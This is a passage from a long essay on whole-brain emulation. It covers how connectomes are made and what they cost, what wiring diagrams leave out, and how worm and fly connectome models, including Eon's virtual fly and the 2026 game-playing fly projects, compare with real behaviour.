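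Even a generic brain needs wiring that works, and nobody knows how precise it has to be. The human-scale simulations run so far took their wiring from statistics, and none of them can think. Researchers could instead map one human brain completely and fill in the missing values from other brains. They can't average several maps, because neurons in one person's cortex don't correspond one to one with those in another's.

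### Growing a brain from a genome

Another way to avoid scanning a brain would be to simulate its development from a fertilised egg. Laboratories can sequence a human genome for less than a thousand dollars, and the sequence fits in under a gigabyte.

The egg has a starting state too, including its proteins and RNA, so this approach still requires some measurement. It also requires far more computation if the program follows individual molecules. A human egg is about a tenth of a millimetre across, so its volume is about 15 million times that of the minimal bacterium Luthey-Schulten's group simulated. If the work grows in proportion to volume, an exascale computer would need almost 70 years to simulate the egg's first day. At this level of detail, simulating one second of a full-sized brain would take about three million years, and simulating 20 years of its life would take around 2 × 10^15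 years.

Treating each cell as a unit that follows rules for dividing, moving and growing fibres would take much less computation. If the brain has 170 billion cells and each needs a million operations per simulated minute, nine months of development would take about 7 × 10^22 operations, or less than a day on an exascale computer. But nobody knows the rules well enough to write this program. Biologists would have to work out how each type of cell responds to the chemical signals around it, by measuring embryos instead of adult brains.

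If simulating a brain's development from a genome worked, the result would be a newborn's brain. It would need a simulated body, people to talk to and years of experience before it could do what an adult brain does. It wouldn't be a copy of the genome donor's brain, because chance and experience also affect how a brain develops. Zanichelli and colleagues note that genetically identical mice differ consistently in anxiety, exploration and sociability even under standardised laboratory conditions.

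### How researchers make a connectome

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap at a synapse is only 20 to 30 nanometres across. To trace them, researchers generally want each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, to be 10 to 20 nanometres wide. Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopes, and the process has five stages:

1. **Fixing.** Chemicals pumped through the blood vessels lock the tissue's structure in place. Technicians then remove the brain, stain it with heavy metals that make cell membranes visible and embed it in resin.
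2. **Slicing.** A diamond knife cuts the block into sections 30 to 40 nanometres thick.
3. **Imaging.** Microscopes photograph each section in many overlapping tiles. Software stitches the tiles together and aligns each section with its neighbours.
4. **Tracing.** Artificial neural networks work out which voxels belong to the same cell and where the synapses are.
5. **Proofreading.** People look for places where the software has split one neuron into pieces or merged two neurons into one, and correct them.

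An axon one millimetre long can pass through 25,000 sections. A single mistake in tracing it can assign the rest of the axon, and the synapses on it, to the wrong cell.

The process destroys the tissue, so it can't map the brain of someone who will go on living or show the same brain at two different times.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse and of human

In 1979 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, gave "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue", together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of something impossible. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) came close to achieving it in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They showed videos to a mouse while recording about 76,000 neurons in its visual cortex, then mapped the same tissue. While the tissue was being cut into sections, staff watched the knife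 in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it before it ruined several sections in a row. Five microscopes then took about six months to image the sections.

*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) maps human tissue in the same way, but without recordings. Surgeons had removed the tissue from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach a damaged area underneath. It looked normal under a light microscope, though epilepsy or its treatment may have changed it subtly.

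| | Mouse cortex (2025) | Human cortex (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Sections cut | 27,972 | 5,019 |
| Cells | more than 200,000 | about 57,000 |
| Synapses detected | 524 million | 150 million |
| Data | 2 petabytes | 1.4 petabytes |
| Proofread neurons | 1,433 (axons, to varying extents) | 104 |

Only about 16,000 of the human cells are neurons, according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*. The rest are mostly glia, with some blood vessel cells.

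Neither sample is a complete wiring diagram yet. The software found 89% of the synapses in test regions of the mouse tissue. In the human tissue it found 89% of excitatory synapses and 65% of inhibitory ones. Axons are the hardest part to trace. A mouse axon typically needed 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week, so one axon can take from a day to more than two weeks. Bae and colleagues describe one fully proofread neuron that formed 1,412 synapses onto other cells. A quarter of these were on fragments that the software hadn't connected to any cell body.

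### Scaling up to a whole brain

A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres. At 10 nanometres per voxel, that is 5 × 10^17 voxels, or about 1 exabyte (10^18 bytes) at two bytes each. *On human nanoscale synaptome* reaches the same figure by multiplying the mouse sample's 2 petabytes by 500. A human brain of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres would need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2,000 to 2,800 exabytes). One estimate puts the world's available digital storage in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes.

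Storage is probably not the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues report a compression method that shrinks such images up to 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace, which would reduce the images of a human brain to around 20 exabytes. The finished map would be much smaller, at 2.5 petabytes for 10^14 synapses with 25 bytes each. But researchers would be unwise to delete the images after tracing, because they don't yet know which other details an emulation needs.

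Imaging takes longer to speed up. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones and average up to 200 million voxels a second, allowing for downtime. Twenty of them would take about four years to image a mouse brain. One would take about 190,000 years to image a human brain, so finishing in ten years would require 19,000 microscopes. At $500,000 each, the low end of the current price range, they would cost almost $10 billion, not including the cost of tracing the neurons.

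### What it costs per neuron

The first connectome, of a worm with about 300 neurons, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. Mammalian neurons cost more to map because they are larger and have more branches. Proofreading one mouse pyramidal cell in the cubic-millimetre sample takes about 40 hours, and Asimov Press puts proofreading for rodents at about $1,000 per neuron. To map a whole brain for around $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

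In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and human proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks that a first mouse map could cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars. His estimate depends on three advances, all from 2025:

- **PATHFINDER**, a program from Google Research, puts together many candidate neurons from the traced fragments. A second model then judges whether each has a shape that real neurons have. Its developers reported an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed.
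- **LICONN** replaces the electron microscope with an ordinary light microscope. A gel that swells in water enlarges the tissue about 16 times, which makes synapses big enough to see. In mouse cortex the method captured a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours.
- **PRISM**, from the research organisation E11 Bio, uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of 18 proteins. Software can recognise this barcode on both sides of a damaged area, even across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. The barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

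Proofreading with PATHFINDER covers about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that is the rate for one person using the program, and proofreaders earn $10 an hour, proofreading a mouse brain would cost about $75 million, which fits Schons's estimate. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so proofreading it would cost about $180 billion.

The reported speed comes from high-quality images made with one method and may not carry over to others. Barcoding requires neurons to make the proteins themselves, so the viruses must reach nearly all of them while the brain is alive. The best virus that researchers can inject into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of cells.

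Schons extrapolates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. Yet the same essay suggests tens of billions for a complete human emulation by the late 2040s, which is less than the connectome alone would cost. He adds that the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that. The mouse figures have better support, because researchers have tested all three methods on mouse tissue.

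### What the map leaves out

An electron microscope shows the shape of a neuron but very little of its chemistry. Software can infer some of the missing information from appearance. It classified synapses in the human sample as excitatory or inhibitory, and was right about 86% of the time.

A synapse's size also gives an estimate of its strength. In 2021 Simone Holler, Gregor Schuhknecht and colleagues recorded from pairs of connected pyramidal cells in slices of mouse cortex. They measured how much a spike in one cell changed the voltage of the other, then used an electron microscope to find the synapses between them. Strength increased in proportion to size. This is the best evidence so far that a map can supply the weights a simulation needs, but it comes from one type of connection in one part of the cortex, and the relationship between size and strength may differ in other kinds of synapse.

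Nobody has a similar rule for ion channels. Two neurons with the same shape can fire differently, one steadily and the other in bursts, because their membranes contain different channels. The human genome has more than 140 genes for voltage-gated channels and their close relatives, and standard electron microscope images don't show which of these channels a neuron has, how many, or where. The images don't show learning rules either. A large synapse may have grown through experience, but a single image can't show how much it would grow after the next hundred spikes.

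According to *BRAINCELL modelling platform for stochastic nanoscale organisation and dynamic extracellular signalling*, the chemicals usually used to preserve tissue also reportedly distort its finest structures, especially the thin branches of astrocytes and the spaces between cells. A model that needed the exact shape of these branches would therefore start with the wrong values.

Light microscopy can show some of the chemistry, because researchers can attach coloured labels to particular proteins. Researchers have used LICONN to label the proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and others that form gap junctions. Its developers also trained a network to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the shape of the tissue alone. Current methods can label about 20 proteins in one specimen, but Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds.

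An approach that takes less work is to identify each neuron's type from its shape and connections, then give it the channels typical of that type. Researchers using the mouse sample have matched some inhibitory neurons to types defined by gene activity. The approach assumes the differences between cells of the same type don't matter much.

### Why recordings don't fill the gap

If the map doesn't show a neuron's properties, researchers could try to work them out from its activity. They would record the brain, then adjust the model until it produced the same spikes. But many different models can produce the same spikes.

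Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder demonstrated this in 2004 with a small network that controls stomach movements in lobsters and crabs. Its cells fire repeatedly in a fixed order. The researchers modeled it with three cells and seven synapses. They tried several versions of each cell, with different amounts of each ion channel, and five or six strengths for each synapse, which gave 20,250,000 combinations. About 450,000 of these, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range of real animals. Some had very different channel amounts and synapse strengths but produced almost the same rhythm. So even a perfect recording of the rhythm couldn't show which set of values a particular animal had.

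This is a serious problem for copying a person. Two models that match during a recording may behave differently when the brain gets warmer, receives a drug or learns something new. It matters less for making a generic brain, because any of the 450,000 solutions would do. But averaging measurements from different animals may not produce one of them. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch, Marder and colleagues took a group of model neurons that all fired in the same pattern and built a new one with their average channel densities, but it fired in a different pattern.

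Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how much a connectome narrows the possibilities in a theoretical paper published in 2025. They created an artificial "teacher" network to stand for the brain, and a "student" network with the same wiring but unknown cell properties. They trained the student to match the teacher's activity. With recordings from only a few of the teacher's neurons, the student often matched those neurons but got the rest wrong. With more than a certain number of recorded neurons, it predicted the unrecorded ones too. That number depended mainly on how many independent patterns the network's activity contained, and it could be much smaller than the total number of neurons.

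If this applies to real brains, researchers might need to record only a small fraction of the neurons. But the task would be harder in practice. The networks were much simpler than a brain, the student network had accurate wiring, and neither network learned during the test. A person also encounters a great many situations, and those that the recordings didn't cover may produce new patterns of activity.

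Recording even a small fraction of a human brain is far beyond what anyone can do today. In mice, microscopes can record up to a million neurons at once, about 1% of the brain, but only to a depth of about a millimetre and at two images a second, too slow to separate individual spikes. In people, surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time from a single probe, for 10 to 20 minutes during operations. The Allen Institute, a Seattle research institute that contributed to the 2025 report, said in May 2026 that scientists would need to infer the function of "some neurons" from their connections and the molecules they release. With today's recording methods, they would have to do this for nearly all the neurons in a human brain.

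Stimulating neurons provides better evidence than just watching them, because it shows which cells affect which. A connectome would reduce the number of pairs to test, since neurons with no synapse between them probably have little direct effect on each other. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the reduction could be about ten-thousandfold in the fly. A human brain would still have something like 10^14 connected pairs to test.

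The most realistic plan is therefore to learn how structure relates to function in animals where researchers can measure both, then apply that relationship to human maps. Studies of the mouse sample, a first test of this plan, found that excitatory neurons with similar responses to the videos were more likely to connect to each other, both within and between visual areas. This helps predict roughly what a neuron responds to, but it is far from enough to determine the neuron's channels or learning rules.

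### Does quantum mechanics forbid a copy?

No procedure can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, a result called the no-cloning theorem. A machine that could copy a qubit would turn 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine would turn the superposition a·0 + b·1 into a·00 + b·11. Two exact copies would be (a·0 + b·1)(a·0 + b·1), which also contains the terms ab·01 and ab·10, so the machine fails whenever a and b are both nonzero.

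In a 2013 essay on free will, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson speculated that chaos in the brain might amplify the quantum events that affect when individual ion channels open, until they changed what someone decided to do. If those events depended on quantum states that nobody could measure without disturbing them, nobody could copy a person well enough to predict that person's choices. Aaronson wrote that future neuroscience could refute this idea, for example by showing that the brain's information processing is cleanly separate from the molecular noise underneath.

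The theorem doesn't prevent copying things that can be measured without disturbing them, such as the letters on a page or the size of a synapse. Long-term memories seem to depend on lasting structures of this kind. During some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient to below 20 °C and stop the circulation for about half an hour. Electrodes on the scalp detect no brain activity, yet patients usually wake up with their memories and personality intact. These memories therefore can't be stored in a pattern of neural firing that has to keep going.

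The operations don't prove that quantum details are irrelevant, because scalp electrodes miss small signals and molecules keep moving at 18 °C. But a quantum state that held a memory would have to last for decades in warm tissue, and even Fisher's nuclear spins, the most durable candidate proposed, would not last nearly that long.

Aaronson's argument is stronger when it concerns prediction. A copy and the original might soon make different choices, because random events would affect them differently. Premise 3 allows for such differences. The theorem doesn't matter for a generic brain, because there is no original to copy.

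## What complete wiring diagrams have delivered in the worm and the fly

For a human brain, computing and measurement are both serious obstacles, so it is hard to tell how much each matters. In small animals, the computing is easy. Max Schons, writing for Asimov Press, notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302. Today's gaming computers can run the roughly 140,000 neurons of a fruit fly's brain. Researchers have wiring diagrams for both animals, so the remaining faults in their models must have other causes.

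### Forty years with the worm's wiring

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm in 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) describes a major gap among the ventral cord neurons, which researchers later filled by assuming, without good reason, that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest.

Neuroscientists still have no generally accepted emulation of the worm, as critics of brain emulation often point out. Schons blames a lack of data. Researchers need recordings of neural activity to fill in what the wiring diagram leaves out, and the best recordings capture about half the neurons in a worm that can't move and less than a third in one that can. A crawling worm is hard to record because its head, which is 50 micrometres wide, swings nearly twice that distance every second, and its body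 bends into shapes that current software can't follow.

### Activating the worm's neurons one at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured directly how signals travel between the worm's neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when their calcium level rises. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron for up to half a second and recorded how the others responded. The combined results from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

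The team then simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram. They set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses and used data on gene activity to decide whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs with a larger predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. But across all pairs R², the usual measure of agreement, was below zero, which means that predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

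The mismatch might have come from incorrect connection strengths and signs, so the researchers fitted both to the measurements without adding connections that the diagram lacked. The fit improved but was still poor. It was also somewhat better, though still not good enough, in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides and monoamines normally, which suggests that part of the mismatch comes from chemicals that spread outside the synapses.

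The neuron RID is a clear example. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the wiring model predicted that activating it would have no effect on three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, sometimes in less than a second.

The experiment was limited because the worms couldn't move, and their genetic changes made them sluggish even when free, with an average speed of 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second instead of 0.15. The wiring model also relied on assumptions about timing that may be wrong. But some of the mismatch doesn't depend on any model, because many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse showed no response. Responses also varied between trials and between worms, and some switched between excitation and inhibition,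 which a model with one fixed strength per connection can't reproduce.

Randi and colleagues' model built from the measured responses predicted which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm better than a model built from the wiring. This supports Schons's reply to the critics, because the worm became easier to model once researchers had measured how its neurons affect one another.

Recent models reproduce only parts of the worm's behaviour. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues connected compartment models of worm neurons to a simulated body, which moved towards an attractive chemical along a zigzag path like a real worm's. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers a smaller set of neurons that control crawling. Without any input, the simulated network settles into a state that favours moving forwards, a bias that another study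 had also found in the worm's network.

### A fly brain built almost entirely from wiring

In 2023 the FlyWire Consortium completed the first connectome of an adult fly's brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned it into a working model with almost no fitting. They represented all 127,400 neurons as identical leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and took the resting voltage, threshold and delays from earlier studies. When neuron j fires, it changes the input to neuron i by

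w_ij = s_j n_ij W

Here n_ij is the number of synapses from j to i, and s_j is +1 or −1, depending on whether software predicts that j's neurotransmitter excites or inhibits. W, the strength of a single synapse, is the same throughout the brain and was the only number the researchers adjusted. Every neuron stays silent until something stimulates it.

The first tests were about feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its mouthpart, called the proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest section. When the researchers made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

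They also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did. So did four of the 95 types it had predicted would have no effect. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Only 14 types had any effect, so guessing "no effect" every time would have scored 87% but missed all 14.

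The model also predicted that taste neurons called Ir94e inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions. The first was unexpected because biologists had thought these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt.

For grooming, the team stimulated 147 touch-sensitive antennal neurons in the model. The model identified the main neurons that earlier experiments had linked to antennal grooming. It also predicted that one group of antennal neurons would strongly activate a grooming neuron called aBN1 and that another would not, even though both groups have many synapses onto it. Recordings from flies showed the same difference. The wiring suggests that the second group also excites inhibitory neurons, which cancel its direct effect.

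The researchers tested 164 predictions in all, and 91% were correct. Excluding the 106-type experiment, in which most of the correct answers were "no effect", 84% were correct.

The model also gets some neurons wrong. In living flies, activating a neuron type called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent at rest, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. It was also wrong about a type called Usnea, which seems to work by releasing neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues expect poor results wherever constant inhibition or neuromodulators are important, and they don't expect the model's exact firing rates to be accurate.

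### Training the fly's visual system on a task

Switching on a few taste neurons is a simple test. Detecting motion is harder because the brain has to compare what the eye sees now with what it saw a moment ago. That comparison depends on how quickly each cell responds, which a connectome doesn't show.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, found these values by training. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The fly's visual system has hundreds of nearly identical columns, so they could give all neurons of one type the same properties. That left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million for a network of the same size with unknown wiring. They then used deep learning to adjust these numbers until the network could estimate how things in video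 clips were moving, without using any recordings of neurons.

They trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to darkness, and that the T4 and T5 cells detect motion. Both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the real wiring but random cell properties, the model could predict the responses to light and darkness but was poor at predicting which direction of motion each cell prefers. With training but only a rough map of which cell types connect, it did poorly overall.

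Even together, the wiring and the task didn't fully determine how the trained networks worked. One type of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. It did the same in some of the 50 trained networks, but in others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the upward group, 5.316 for the downward group and 5.357 for the group with no preference. Networks with identical wiring and almost equal performance can therefore work differently inside, much as Prinz, Bucher and Marder found for the stomach rhythm of lobsters and crabs.

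For the fly's visual system, researchers could choose a suitable task and check the results against decades of recordings. Most parts of a human brain have no such well-defined task, and the human cortex isn't made of identical columns that would reduce the unknowns to a few hundred.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating. Eon claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In the announcement, quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Eon credited the behaviours to the emulated brain's "own circuit dynamics" and said the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That matches the score in the 106-type experiment, where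 guessing gets 87%.

A few days later the company published a more careful account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study, is Eon's head of engineering, and the virtual fly's brain is essentially his earlier model. Its body is an existing simulation with 87 joints. The program repeats four steps:

1. Events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons. Virtual dust, for example, activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
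2. The brain model calculates how its neurons respond over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few output neurons and turns their activity into simple commands. Two types control steering, another sets forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding.
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

The leg movements come from separate controllers that engineers trained to imitate walking flies. The wiring helps determine when the fly turns, grooms or eats, but not how it moves its legs. The team set by hand how strongly each event activates the sensory neurons and how much each output neuron affects the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and Eon used only a handful. The program also includes Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, but Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely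 affects what the fly does.

Eon says its virtual fly largely lacks learning, plasticity, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger. Unlike a real fly, it can't respond differently to sugar when it is full or learn to avoid a smell that came with a shock. The company adds that its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

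Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx*, a study that shows realistic walking proves little. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body, linking the body's sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements like those of real flies.

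The simulated fly walks very realistically, although worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. All the learning took place in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues write that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's wiring. Their model simulates a walking fly but doesn't emulate either animal's nervous system.

In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the visual system study, said that any random network might also make Eon's fly walk, and that Eon hadn't published enough detail to show whether its model did better. The article reports that Eon connected the parts using deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but Eon's account mentions only imitation-trained controllers and hand-chosen links. Shiu partly agreed with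 the critics and said it was fair to call the result "not a full blown copy of a fly".

This criticism is strongest for walking and weaker for grooming and feeding. Eon's fly grooms and feeds because activity spreads through the connectome to neurons that control those actions in real flies, and a randomly wired brain would probably not do that. But Shiu and colleagues had already shown this without simulating a body, so the video added little evidence about the brain model.

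### The game-playing flies of September 2026

Eon's model had no ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so its brain had no biological route to the legs. Two connectomes published in 2026 include the nerve cord. A team led by Harvard Medical School and Princeton published the first in June, according to Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026). Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the second, of a male fly, on 3 September in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). The male connectome contains 166,691 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

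The male connectome is free to download. Two days after its publication, graduate student Evan Sinclair Smith showed a fly in the video game *Minecraft* whose actions depended on simulated activity in the connectome, as Huxiu's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026) reports. Others soon linked the connectome to *Doom*, *Super Mario 64* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Pinheiro's *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (2026) describes one *Minecraft* version whose programmer left out connections with fewer than five synapses and compressed the rest to about 23 megabytes.

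In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault found that most of these projects whose code he could locate don't show a complete path from sensation to movement. The maker of the *Beat Saber* fly said that it was overtrained on one song and couldn't play others, so it wasn't relying much on what it saw. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects, where programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or used deep learning to adjust it.

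The table shows where the parts of such a model usually come from.

| Part | Source |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Connectome |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | Software's prediction from the images |
| Thresholds and delays | Earlier experiments or guesses, often one value for all neurons |
| Overall strength of a synapse | Trial and error |
| How the game stimulates sensory neurons | The programmer |
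| How activity becomes button presses | The programmer or a trained network |
| How synapses change with experience | Usually missing |

The maker of the *Doom* fly tried to add the missing learning. Whenever the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a training signal, according to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026). Real flies use dopamine neurons to learn from punishment. But the model can learn from this signal only if the program also has a rule for how dopamine changes each synapse, and the connectome doesn't contain one.

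### Why wiring seems to explain more in the fly

Shiu and colleagues' model seems far more successful than the wiring model of the worm, but its tests were easier. It mostly predicted whether a neuron would respond or a behaviour would occur, in two circuits that biologists already understood well. Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses in thousands of pairs of neurons throughout the worm's head. A fly model might also do badly on a test like that.

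The animals also differ. Most worm neurons don't fire spikes, and Randi and colleagues suggest that neuropeptide signalling may be particularly effective in such a small body. Fly brains vary little between individuals. Mineault notes that wiring largely determines what fly circuits do, while learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex.

The lack of learning is therefore a bigger problem for human emulation than it appears from these demonstrations. A fly that can't learn still feeds and grooms, but a species-generic human emulation would need normal human learning ability. None of these whole-brain fly models can learn even as well as a fly does.

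Sebastian Seung, one of the leaders of FlyWire, describes the recent models in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* as the start of "an entirely new field". Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, recommend collecting wiring, recordings and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies. Modellers could then add or remove one biological detail at a time and see whether the predictions changed, before anyone paid to do the same for a mammalian brain.

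## Which details can be left out

Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain in real time range from about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the simplest model neurons to 10^45 FLOP/s for every atom. An exascale computer is about 2,500 times faster than the first figure requires, and no machine anyone could plausibly build would reach the second. Whether brain emulation is tractable therefore depends mainly on how much detail a model can leave out and still think. The amount of detail also determines how much measurement is needed, because researchers must measure or infer everything the model includes.

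### The roadmap's levels

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala proposed at a workshop in Oxford the year before. Each level from 5 to 10 adds detail to the one before it. The last column shows how long an exascale computer would take to simulate one second of brain activity.

| Level | What the model tracks | Storage (bytes) | FLOP/s in real time | Time per simulated second |
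|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing, as in classic AI | no estimate | no estimate | |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | 3 × 10^7 | no estimate | |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 5 × 10^13 | 10^15 | 1 millisecond |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and changing synapses | 8 × 10^15 | 10^18 | 1 second |
| 5 | Ion channels and voltages in compartments | 10^16 | 10^22 | 3 hours |
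| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 | 10^25 | 4 months |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, gene expression | 10^19 | 10^26 | 3 years |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^27 | 30 years |
| 9 | Locations of complexes inside the cell | 10^21 | 10^30 | 30,000 years |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10^26 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^17 years |
| 11 | Quantum states | no estimate | no estimate | |

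Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for level 4 seems to contain a mistake. They assume 10^15 connections, ten operations for each and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to 10^19. An event-driven program would need far fewer operations than either the published figure or 10^19. The big jump from level 9 to level 10 comes mostly from shorter time steps, which raise the number of steps per simulated second from a million to 10^15.

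An informal poll at the workshop was the only vote on the required level. Most participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about less detailed models, and two thought early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to one person's brain needs at least level 4, and that capturing everything ion channels and chemical signals contribute probably needs level 6 or finer.

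This is weak evidence. The roadmap's acknowledgments name only 13 participants, including an economist and a philosopher. A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute assumed a level near detailed electrophysiology, but that assumption came from the same workshop. The consensus also covers a wide range, because level 6 needs ten million times as much computing as level 4. Extrapolating from hardware trends, Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy enough computing for level 4 sometime between 2019 and 2042, and for level 6 between 2044 and 2087.

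They also rated how likely an emulation was to need extra features, calling unknown neuromodulators "very likely", the spread of chemicals between cells "somewhat likely" and glia only "possible". Since then, the experiments on zebrafish that give up swimming have strengthened the case for including glia. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still listed which biological details are necessary as an unresolved question.

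### The noise floor

Brains work even though their parts are unreliable. A synapse often releases no neurotransmitter when a spike arrives, ion channels open and close at random, and heat keeps every molecule moving. As a result, a brain's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial. The size of this variation is the noise floor, and it gives a reason to leave out finer detail:

1. Some quantity in the brain, such as a neuron's voltage, varies at random by about δ between trials.
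2. The brain does its job anyway.
3. Its job therefore can't depend on differences in that quantity much smaller than δ.
4. A model that gets the quantity right to within δ can do the same job.

Sandberg and Bostrom answer the objection that a digital computer can't copy an analogue brain by arguing that the copy needn't be more precise than the brain's own noise allows. Storing a quantity in M bits gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels, or 6 decibels per bit. If a neuron's voltage varies over 100 millivolts, 13 bits divide that range into 8,192 steps of about 12 microvolts each. Background noise in recordings from brain tissue is tens of microvolts, so more bits would add little.

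The same reasoning applies to energy. At body temperature, random thermal motion involves energies of about 4 × 10^-21 joules, and a model can usually ignore energy differences smaller than that. Sandberg and Bostrom make an exception for parts of the brain that are isolated from their surroundings. The nuclear spins in Matthew Fisher's proposal would have to be isolated in this way to matter.

Step 4 is safe only if the model's errors are random and independent, as the noise is. Suppose a neuron adds up the signals from 10,000 equally strong synapses, and each one varies independently by 10%. The variations mostly cancel, so the total varies by only 0.1%. If a model instead makes every synapse 10% too strong, the total is 10% too high, a hundred times the natural variation. An error that looks harmless in one synapse can make the whole network behave wrongly, so modellers have to compare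 errors with the noise floor for groups of cells as well as for single parts.

Noise can also be useful. A signal too weak to make a neuron fire by itself can still do so when random fluctuations push the voltage over the threshold, an effect called stochastic resonance. Researchers have demonstrated it in sensory cells that respond to movement. To reproduce this effect, a model needs noise of about the right strength, but a random number generator can supply it, so the model doesn't need to calculate where each fluctuation came from.

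The thermal noise argument justifies leaving out random fluctuations, but not regular effects. Heat prevents a brain from relying on the exact position of one adenosine molecule, but a raised level of adenosine can still make a fish give up. Even fine chemical detail can therefore be well above the noise.

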